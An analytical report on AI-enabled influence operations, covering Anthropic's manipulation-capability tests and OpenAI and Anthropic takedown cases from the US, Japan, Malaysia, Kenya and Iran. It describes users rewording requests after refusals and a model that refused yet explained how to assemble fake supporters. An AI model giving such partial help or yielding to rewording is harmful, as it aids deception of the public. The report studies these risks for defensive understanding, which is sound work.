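In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed to run an operation autonomously. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range the company associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 when it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust, and change what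 they believe over a long period without their noticing.

Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appears to be *saturated*, meaning that the model scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish good performance from better performance. The other reason is that Tier 2 partly concerns people, whereas Claude plays the targets in the test. A simulated target can write as if it has come to trust an account, but this kind of test cannot show that a real person would trust it.

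Both reasons are sound, but they leave questions unanswered. In the polarization scenario, Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1, although Opus 5 was supposedly well below autonomous operation and Mythos 5.1 was in the range for Tier 2. Either the last few points are much harder to earn than the rest, or the scores separate these models poorly. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the helpful-only version of that model was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. By then, two of Anthropic's models were near the top of the scale, and the company no longer trusted the scale to separate them.

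Of the tests here, the polarization scenario comes closest to asking a model to find grievances, because the model has to identify a society's divisions itself. But this is still far from finding a latent grievance. The major divisions between demographic groups are familiar from decades of news coverage, so a model could name most of them without studying anyone. The targets are also Claude, so the simulated population reflects the model's own picture of what people resent. If real shift workers had a complaint that Claude had not learned about, the simulated shift workers would not have it either.

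### From partial scores to whole campaigns

A score of 59.5% sounds like more than half of a campaign. But a campaign can fail at any of its steps, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose it has ten steps, each of which the model gets right 60% of the time, and suppose that success at one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting all ten right is

*0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006*

or 0.6%, which is about one campaign in 165. To have an even chance of completing all ten, the model would need to get each step right about 93% of the time.

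The calculation is harsh because it allows only one attempt at each step. If the model could notice its failures and try each step up to three times, it would get through a given step with a probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and through all ten about 52% of the time. A model with a 60% success rate per attempt could therefore finish almost no campaigns or about half of them, depending on whether it recovers from mistakes. This is a good reason for Anthropic to put obstacles in its test. Some failures can't be fixed by trying again, though, such as a lack of discretion that leads journalists to expose the campaign.

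A model that gets six steps out of ten right would fail at running a campaign alone, but it could save a small team much of its work, since people would only have to fix the other four. A partial score may therefore be more informative about uplift than about autonomy. But to measure uplift, Anthropic would also have to test a team without the model on the same scenario, and the system card includes no such comparison.

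A high score can mislead too, because tasks differ in importance. If three of a checklist's 32 equally weighted points were about earning people's trust, a model could miss all three and still score 29, even though those three would matter more than the rest to anyone trying to start a real movement.

### What the released models refused

The scores above are for versions of Claude that the public can't use. The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario, both in September and in earlier releases.

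Anthropic also tests how its models respond to single election-related requests, based on patterns in real use. Mythos 5.1 gave an unacceptable response to about one of 300 requests that broke the company's rules, and refused none of 300 legitimate requests. But it responded appropriately in only 90% of longer conversations where the user keeps pressing, about the same as other recent Claude models. In one, a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model refused each time, but also described how someone could put such a list together. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations.

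These refusals are reassuring about blatant requests. Both of Anthropic's scenarios obviously break its rules, so refusing them takes little judgement. Requests from a campaign built around a latent grievance would be less obviously wrong. A riders' association might legitimately ask what the town's shift workers complain about, who sits on the council and how to word a petition. A taxi firm planning to set up a fake riders' association could ask the same questions. The deception lies in who is asking and what they do with the answers, and the model may have no information about either.

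Refusals by one company's models also do little to stop somebody who uses another's. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4, which anyone can download, played the operators in the two simulations of whole networks. This was research on an imitation platform, so the studies don't measure how often the same models would refuse to play that role on a real one.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

A simulated public is probably too easy to influence in some ways, partly because its members pay close attention. Orlando and colleagues told their ordinary users that they were taking part in online discussions about the topic, and the software recommended up to 100 posts to each of them in every round. Each civilian in IO Factory had 50 to 60 measured encounters with posts. Most real people don't follow politics this closely, and the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested rarely got a chance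 to raise its subject.

The campaigns were also large relative to the public. Orlando and colleagues had one operator for every four ordinary users, a ratio that would require 250,000 accounts in a city with a million adults. Olejnik and colleagues had one for every ten civilians. About half of the civilians in IO Factory interacted with an operator, whereas a tiny share of Twitter users saw most of what the Internet Research Agency posted in 2016.

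Simulated people also don't risk their jobs, give up an evening, or face embarrassment in front of their neighbors when they adopt a hashtag. Simulations are therefore least informative about high-risk activism of the kind that McAdam studied.

Another problem is that the same model often runs the campaign and plays its audience. In the study by Orlando and colleagues, Llama wrote both the posts and the reactions to them. In IO Factory, Gemma wrote the posts, played the civilians and judged how persuasive the posts were. In Anthropic's test, Claude ran the campaigns and played the targets. A model may well find its own style more convincing than other readers would. El and Zou avoided this problem by having an OpenAI model judge what Llama and Qwen wrote. Theirs is also the study whose results held up with people, at least for product descriptions.

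In other ways, simulated people may be too hard to influence. Models are poor at simulating belief in conspiracy theories, so a rumor that would spread quickly through a real town might not spread among simulated residents who ask for evidence. And if simulated towns generally have as few extreme opinions as the simulated Baltimore did, a campaign that needed a few very angry people to start it would seem to fail.

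The most serious gap is that a simulated citizen has no latent grievance unless a researcher writes one into the description or the model supplies it without being told to. Among real people, a message can become powerful as soon as somebody voices anger that others have kept to themselves for years. Kuran's account of 1989 depends on this. A campaign that found a real latent grievance could therefore do badly in simulation even if it would do well with real people. A search that used simulations to choose among causes would then reject the kind of cause it was meant to find.

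These errors push in different directions, and nobody knows which are larger, so it isn't safe to treat a simulated result as an upper or lower bound on the real one. There is some evidence that models are good at predicting which messages will work better than others. El and Zou cite an unpublished study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. But the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly three times as large as the real one. Survey experiments also test one message on one person at a time, and a movement depends on what people do after seeing what others have done.

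A simulator would be more credible if it could reproduce the results of past experiments. The basic income study would be a hard test, because the covert argument had so much less effect than the open conversation. A simulator whose civilians are always ready to talk politics would probably get the covert result badly wrong, and comparing the simulated result with the real one would show by how much. The simulated participants would also have to come from a model that was not trained on the study.

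## What AI companies and platforms found when they shut campaigns down

Real campaigns can show what people who want to sway a public actually ask a model to do, which a simulation can't. When an AI company suspects someone is using its model for an influence operation, its investigators can read the user's requests and the model's answers. They then search social media for the same text to see where it appeared and whether anyone responded. The company bans the accounts and publishes some of the cases.

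The table compares seven campaigns by who chose the grievance, what the model did, what it refused to do and how far the campaign spread. The first case comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the next two from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the last four from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The companies assigned the Breakout Scale categories themselves.

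| Campaign | Who chose the grievance | What the model did | What it refused | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data centers | Operators probably based in China | Wrote comments and made cartoons about electricity bills | Personal attacks on a Chinese dissident | No category given; no evidence of meaningful breakout |
| Sanae Takaichi, Japan | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports | To help plan the campaign | No category given; almost no engagement |
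| "Fish Food", several countries | Operators linked to a Russian media network | Wrote posts, translated and edited sales pitches | None reported | Top of Category Three |
| Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | Built software to profile voters and run fake accounts | Several requests, including some about a defamatory dossier | Category Two |
| Kenya | One local operator | Turned talking points into posts that read like grassroots opinion | None reported | Category One |
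| Iranian exile group | People linked to the group | Impersonated an activist and profiled people in Iran | None reported | Category Two |
| Iranian state planners | Three propaganda institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts | None reported | Category Three |

The companies don't list every refusal, so a model may have refused some requests in campaigns marked "None reported." The second column shows that people chose the grievance in all seven campaigns. Neither company describes a user who asked a model what a population was unhappy about and then built a movement on the answer.

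### Chinese accounts and American data centers

American grid operators pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and households eventually pay for this in their bills. A capacity auction sets the price. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that the price hit its cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day in the auction for 2027/2028 held by PJM, a large grid operator, and that PJM still fell short of its reliability target. Local newspapers covered the auction, and many Americans were already worried that data centers would raise their bills.

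The users OpenAI banned wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional paper's report about auction prices. They also supplied the argument that data centers and AI raise peak demand, which raises capacity prices, and that ordinary households pay for it. Accounts posing as Americans then posted ChatGPT's comments and images on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI believes the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

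The facts therefore came from a newspaper, and the users added the blame. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the same users targeted, but OpenAI doesn't mention it refusing any requests about data centers. A request for a cartoon about electricity prices looks the same whether it comes from a worried household in Ohio or a contractor in China.

OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story that quotes him, also cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities.

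On August 27, nearly three months after OpenAI's report, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X did not say who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the rest had been doing.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University took an obscure hashtag about capacity auctions from X's screenshots and searched for it in a database that keeps material from suspended accounts. Stan reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. His search covered only one hashtag, so it doesn't show what the rest of the 200 accounts did, but X has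 published nothing to suggest that they got more engagement.

The hashtag also appears in OpenAI's report, so the two companies were probably describing some of the same accounts. Renée DiResta, who spent years analyzing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks so too. The announcements are therefore weak evidence that there were two separate campaigns.

### Who gains from the story

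AI companies have a stake in this dispute, since those with unpopular building plans benefit if people think the opposition comes from Beijing. OpenAI depends on data centers, and its report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that both OpenAI and X have "skin in the game", unlike outside researchers.

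Before OpenAI published its report, powerful people were already alleging foreign involvement in the opposition to data centers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. The investor Kevin O'Leary, whose company was planning an enormous data center in Utah, accused a local nonprofit and a political consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Michigan Public reports that both denied it. A spokeswoman said O'Leary had claimed the nonprofit was receiving millions. Its tax documents showed about $200,000 in revenue for 2024, in line with the previous decade.

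The companies' stake is a good reason to be skeptical of which cases they publish and how important they make them sound, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding on reach. OpenAI would have had a better story if the campaign had worked, yet it said plainly that the campaign had not. Linvill, who works for neither company, reached the same conclusion with different data.

Even a failed campaign can do some damage once it is publicized. Many people will have heard only a headline such as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), which goes far beyond what 200 unnoticed accounts can support. X's announcement had 3.2 million views when Stan wrote about it, so far more people learned of the fake posts than ever saw them. Real opponents of a data center now have to explain that they are not Chinese bots, an accusation that developers can easily make. DiResta compares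 this with the mistake that some on the American left made after 2016, when they dismissed real opponents as "Russian bots".

Some foreign accounts did have followers. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account run from Bangladesh that had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centers would harm the state. These facts do not show that a government was behind the account or that its posts changed anyone's mind. But if foreign posts had any influence on this debate, it more likely came from pages like this one than from accounts that X suspended after three posts.

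The genuine opposition got results. O'Leary agreed to shrink the Utah project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns. The Chinese operators had picked a grievance strong enough to make a developer scale back, but they contributed nothing measurable to the opposition.

### A plan that ChatGPT refused

Of these cases, the operation against Sanae Takaichi comes closest to a user asking a model to design a campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had publicly criticized the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

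The user had already worked out six themes. Two attacked Takaichi through negative comments and accusations of far-right sympathies. A third concerned her position on immigration, and a fourth would praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. The last two were complaints about the cost of living and American tariffs. OpenAI says the tariff theme was meant to distract people from relations with China. The user was therefore looking for existing anger to direct at Takaichi or away from Beijing, and showed no interest in what Japanese people most wanted to change.

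ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that used five of the same themes but left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI then found memes across several websites that matched the report, including a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". The memes did not appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. Its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Its posts on X typically had no engagement, and no video on its YouTube channel had more than four views by late November. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of what it posted.

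The refusal apparently did not stop the campaign, and it is hard to say how much difference ChatGPT's help would have made. The hashtag offers one small clue. It was in awkward Japanese at first, and a more natural version, which a fluent model would probably have suggested from the start, appeared in November. Videos with the improved hashtag did no better, because the campaign's accounts had no audience.

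The same user's reports describe a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province alone. One unit claimed to have published more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. That is a success rate below 0.3%, and some of the shares may have come from other fake accounts. An organization that already produces 50,000 posts by hand and by machine has little to gain from producing 500,000 if people don't read them.

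The user also claimed that some Chinese dissidents lost followers or stopped posting because of the harassment. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it takes the claims seriously because the harassment included threats and pressure on families. If the claims are true, this organization was much better at silencing a few known critics than at winning over a foreign public.

### Six posts from one prompt

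One case comes close to a controlled comparison. It involves "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user once generated seven short posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each under a different account.

The most popular of the six posts had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

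The arithmetic mostly supports this. The first post had about 2,600 times as many views as the second, and its account had about 725 times as many followers:

*150,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.25 views per follower*

*57 ÷ 827 ≈ 0.07 views per follower*

So the larger account also got between three and four times as many views per follower. The wording may have helped, or X may have recommended the post more widely because it was already popular. OpenAI gives figures for only these two of the six posts, and we can't tell from views whether the viewers were real or cared. Still, six posts from one prompt differ less in quality than posts from rival campaigns would, yet the two with figures had audiences of very different sizes.

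This fits Tappin's argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. Starting a movement with a model alone also looks difficult, because people with a latent grievance rarely have an account with 600,000 followers. They would have to borrow or buy one, or spend years building it.

The main Fish Food user also had larger plans, and asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The user also asked about elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests on the ground. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

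The Madagascar sketch was aimed more directly at getting people into the streets than any other plan in these reports. But it proposed inflaming protests, which is possible only if they exist or are close to starting, so it assumed the grievance was already there. Investigators found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals. They were a sales pitch, written to impress a client, and may never have found a buyer.

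OpenAI's ratings on the Breakout Scale produced an odd ranking. Fish Food, a network with more than a million subscribers, was placed at the top of Category Three, while a campaign called "Trolling Stone" was placed higher, in low Category Four, because some regional news sites had published its articles. Trolling Stone operated in Argentina and defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested there as an alleged cult leader. It was a clear case of astroturfing, since it published articles and then used fake accounts to comment on them. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and typical posts received fewer than ten reactions.

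### Voters in Malaysia and tweets in Kenya

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a service for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data, election results and millions of voter records. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, which Anthropic calls the country's most sensitive divisions. The company also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society groups.

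Of the seven campaigns, this one used population data most systematically. Any Malaysian journalist could have named race, religion and royalty as subjects, but the software might have helped decide which one to raise in which constituency, which would be a real gain for a campaign. However, census and election records only show where people live and how districts vote, so a model still has to infer what people resent. Anthropic does not report how accurate the profiles were.

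The company's dashboards showed millions of views for one senior official. The views came from the company's own fake accounts, and a user could set how many each target should receive. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. A client who looked only at the dashboard could easily have mistaken these views for popularity, so the company may have deceived its clients more than anyone else. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

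Claude refused several requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated over the wording and kept working toward the same result. In a similar case, a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusals probably made the output less harmful in both cases, but the operations continued.

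For the Kenyan operator, Claude wrote the posts praising a minister over electricity prices and others claiming that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator told Claude to make everything look like spontaneous grassroots comment, and had used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found that the posts circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers, without reaching a real audience.

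Electricity prices were a real complaint in both Kenya and the United States. The American posts tried to make people angrier about them, while the Kenyan posts said the government had already solved the problem. If the Kenyan posts had worked, they would have given people one less reason to organize. They are a small, unsuccessful example of using synthetic consensus to prevent a movement, which Kuran's theory suggests may be easier than starting one.

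### A borrowed friend in Iran

A campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, relied on personal relationships. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to a machine. The operation also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by details such as city, occupation, political views and arrest history.

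McAdam found that friends help people follow through on risky activism, but a new fake account has no existing friendships to draw on. By impersonating an activist, the operators took over the ties he had built. This could work better than using a thousand unfamiliar accounts on X, at least until the real activist speaks to one of his contacts. It could also be far more dangerous for the people involved, since an Iranian who confides in the impersonator may end up in prison if the records leak.

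The group was also openly trying to redirect an existing movement. Most of its material was in Persian, and it replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with its own variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". The operators left the group's name out of first posts so that the posts would seem independent. In Benford and Snow's terms, they linked their frame to an existing pool of sentiment, an old technique that organizers also use honestly. Iranians had supplied the grievance and the original slogan in 2022 without help from a model.

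Anthropic rated this operation Category Two, the same as the Malaysian one, because its content appeared on several platforms but mainly through the group's own outlets. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the group's amplifying accounts drew, and it does not report whether anyone joined the group after talking to the fake activist.

The three Iranian state institutions used Claude for the most extensive planning in any of these cases. It helped them write manuals, a nine-part portfolio for international influence, and hashtag campaigns designed to look as though ordinary citizens had started them. It also drew up plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The content came in six languages, with 20 planned. Anthropic judges that the institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce all this.

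That is fairly good evidence that Claude increased the number of planning documents. It is much weaker evidence that Claude improved the planning, because nobody compared the results with those of a similar team without Claude, and a ministry can produce many plans that have no effect. The campaign reached Category Three after channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread its content. The institutions' supporters already followed those channels.

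Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement. A French advertising agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and got almost no response. Content reached real audiences most widely when state media broadcast it on radio or television. But Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so it is unknown whether they would have failed if left alone.

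### Models that watch for discontent

Some users did ask models to look for discontent, apparently to control it. The second campaign in OpenAI's June report, about American tariffs, involved a user whose vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system. Accounts in that group asked for assessments of the "public opinion risk" from protests, petitions, school bullying cases and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would scan social media for harmful posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

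Anthropic says that in June 2026 it banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Claude sorted posts by their authors' location, demographic group and political leaning. The platform then produced briefings in the style of a government report that covered the mood of each Gulf nationality and recommended counterarguments. The work appears to have been done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance vendor, and Anthropic caught it at the pilot stage.

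Both tools look for grievances in public posts, so, as described earlier, they miss those of people too frightened to post. Neither company says whether the results were any good. The cases suggest that governments and their contractors are the most likely to pay for this kind of search, because they have a standing reason to learn about anger early and the money and data to try. A government can then fix the problem or arrest the first people who complain.

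### Fake institutions with real staff

OpenAI's later reports describe operators who put more effort into building a credible front than into posting in large volumes. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed well-known figures such as Francis Fukuyama and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

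The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and seem to have used it for little of the website itself. Most posts received few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also described an Iranian network of invented journalists and a Russian operation with a fake research organization in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the fake organization claimed to study the Indian diaspora. It recruited local people to do research, and OpenAI believes they worked in good faith, unaware that Russians were in charge. Much of what the organization published appears to have been the recruits' original work.

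This operation got real people to do something, which few of the others did. But these people were staff with research tasks, and it is much easier to recruit people for a job than for a cause. The case shows that a false front can organize sincere people for a while, but not that they would have stayed if they had known who was behind it, or that they shared any grievance to begin with.

### Why takedown reports can mislead

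Takedown reports contain detailed evidence of how a campaign made its material but little evidence of its effects. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation goes live and then relies on public posts and other organizations' data. It can use these to count views and shares, but it can't tell whether a reader voted differently or stayed home from a protest. Platforms can see more of the response, but only on their own sites.

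Outside researchers used to check some of this, because until about 2023 Twitter and other platforms often gave them posts from removed accounts. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. DiResta gives an example from the 2022 US midterm elections, when Twitter released data on six networks it had traced to China and Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes and one had more than 31,000 engagements, which an average would not have shown. X released no comparable data on its 200,000 accounts, so Linvill had to reconstruct part of the campaign from a hashtag.

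DiResta's rule for such cases is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". But weak impact in the published cases doesn't show that every covert campaign has little impact. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and no company can publish a campaign it hasn't detected.

Company reports could make covert campaigns look less or more successful than they are, depending on which ones companies catch. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people run 100 campaigns and ten win a real following. If companies catch 60% of the 90 failures but only 20% of the ten successes, their reports will cover 54 failures and two successes, which suggests a success rate below 4% when the true rate is 10%. If they catch 90% of the successes and still 60% of the failures, the reports will suggest a rate of 14%. Successful campaigns may well be harder to catch, because real followers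 write their own posts, which hide the copied ones. But they may also be easier to catch, because large campaigns attract journalists. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth.

Each AI company also sees only what users do with its own models. One of OpenAI's Russian cases involved a user who also experimented with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an actor whom OpenAI had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Companies can partly fill these gaps by sharing information, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. But banned users can switch to another company's models faster than two companies can share what they know.

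The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company reads users' conversations with these models, and nobody can ban the users. The Chinese official who wanted help against Takaichi claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the official used ChatGPT for the campaign's paperwork while its content was made elsewhere, and OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the official asked ChatGPT to improve the writing in a monthly report. A more careful operator would leave nothing for an AI company to find. Investigators would then have to start from leaked documents or from the posts themselves, as they did with the Chinese company GoLaxy and the PRISONBREAK network.

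## What outside investigators and researchers found

Journalists and academics work from public posts, leaked files and government records. They can't read a banned user's conversations with a model, so they can seldom tell exactly what the model contributed. But they can sometimes find out things that AI companies rarely see, such as who came to a rally or how a board voted after receiving thousands of letters.

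### Two rallies in Houston

People with fake accounts could draw crowds to the street before modern language models existed. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency ran Facebook pages for Americans with opposed identities. Heart of Texas appealed to Texan nationalists, and United Muslims of America posed as a Muslim civic group. Both pages called their followers to the same Islamic center in Houston on May 21, one to protest the "Islamification" of Texas and the other to defend Islamic learning. Real people came to both rallies and shouted at one another. Senator Richard Burr told a hearing in 2017 that promoting the two events had cost about $200.

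The agency was exploiting a dispute that was already public, as it later did with its Instagram memes. The rallies lasted an afternoon and were far from a movement in Tilly's sense. But they show that some people will act on an invitation from a page whose owners they have never met, and the agency needed no more than $200 and a few human writers to get them to do so.

Schroeder and colleagues' evidence on the agency's Twitter posts comes from a study by Eady and colleagues (2023) in *Nature Communications*. Eady's team surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016, worked out which of the posts each could have seen, and found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four agency posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news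 media. Most of the exposure was also among strong Republicans, who needed little persuading.

This is consistent with what happened in Houston. Heart of Texas eventually had about 250,000 followers. Twenty-five of them at the rally would have been 0.01%, and a survey of 1,500 followers would probably have included none of them. A campaign can therefore produce a small crowd without any detectable effect on average opinion, so the crowd is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Eady and colleagues also studied Twitter, while the agency advertised the rallies on Facebook.

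### Calling for a revolt in Iran

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a much more ambitious attempt to get people to act. A network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which the researchers call PRISONBREAK, urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

Darren Linvill, who later searched for the Chinese posts about data centers, found the first 37 accounts. They posted during the same hours, used identical strings of hashtags and had profile pictures that identified nobody. The accounts dated from 2023, but nearly all of them posted nothing until January 2025.

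The network is named for its posts about Israel's bombing of Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel bombed the prison from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. on June 23, 2025, near the end of a 12-day war between the two countries. At 12:05, a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. At 12:36, the accounts began telling residents to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them the area was safe. Iranian authorities later said the strikes had killed 80 people.

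The calls failed to bring a crowd to the prison. Most of the posts had very few views and almost no engagement from real users. One post, with a professionally edited video, had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the network had reshared it several times. Fittarelli and colleagues also suspect that the operators paid to promote some posts. Watching a video also takes much less courage than going to a prison that has just been bombed, so even if every view came from an Iranian in Tehran, the count would not show how many people were willing to go.

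A few days earlier, the network had tried to make opposition look more common than it was. It urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m., an established form of protest in Iran. Between June 20 and 22, it posted at least nine videos that appeared to show neighborhoods doing this. Some of the network's protest videos were copies of clips that unrelated accounts had posted days before, and others had sound taken from another recording. The balcony videos typically had 20,000 to 60,000 views.

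If Kuran is right, such videos could embolden Iranians who had been hiding their opposition. But anyone in Tehran could check them by opening a window at eight o'clock. The report can't establish whether the videos led anyone to join in, which is what an organizer would most want to know.

After the ceasefire, the accounts turned to shortages of water and electricity. These grievances were serious, but they were already public rather than latent. Iran was in its fifth year of drought, and officials had announced in July that Tehran's water might run out within weeks. The network also shared a video of "Baraye", an anthem of the 2022 protests, with new lyrics calling for revolution and AI-generated likenesses of three singers who had been in prison. The video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab wrote its report.

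Fittarelli and colleagues document AI use only in video, images and this song. They present no evidence that a language model chose the water shortage as a theme or planned the calls to storm the prison. PRISONBREAK shows that somebody used AI to try to start an uprising, but not that a model designed it.

Nobody has conclusively established who ran the accounts. Citizen Lab considers an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, the most likely operator. The strongest evidence is the timing, since the fake video appeared while the strikes were still under way and a minute before the first genuine footage the researchers could find. The accounts were also active roughly during Middle Eastern working hours. But a fast team could conceivably have made the video after hearing the first explosions, and the researchers give American involvement a "medium-high" likelihood.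 X has account records that might help settle the question, but it had not replied to Citizen Lab two weeks after receiving the list of accounts.

### What GoLaxy said it could do

Leaked documents can show plans that never appear in public posts, but they often include a company's own advertising. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed 399 pages of internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. According to a *New York Times* article reposted by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly offers to collect data and analyze public sentiment. In the files, it claims it can also reshape opinion on behalf of the Chinese government.

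A system that could look for discontent and then act on it would come close to the one in question here. According to Lawfare's summary, the files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

| Subject | What the files describe, according to researchers | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public opinion | Collection of millions of data points a day | Whether the system can find a grievance before it is public |
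| American targets | Profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures | Whether GoLaxy ever used the profiles in a campaign |
| Hong Kong and Taiwan | Campaigns to influence opinion in both places | How many people saw them, and whether anyone reacted |
| Ties to the state | Work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies | Whether the government directly controls the company |

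The figures on American targets come from ThreatBeat's *Researchers detail new gray zone conflict in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*. They are less alarming than they sound, because any lobbying firm also keeps files on members of Congress, and a company can have a profile of a senator without knowing what would change that senator's mind.

The evidence on Hong Kong and Taiwan is stronger, though descriptions of it vary. Defense One, citing the researchers, says without qualification that GoLaxy has launched campaigns there. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says that the company "apparently deployed" them, and Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that it "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The more cautious wording is better, because a company that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate.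 Another vendor, the Istanbul company that sold election services in Malaysia, filled its own dashboards with fake views. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw GoLaxy's files and took them seriously only after studying them and the company's origins.

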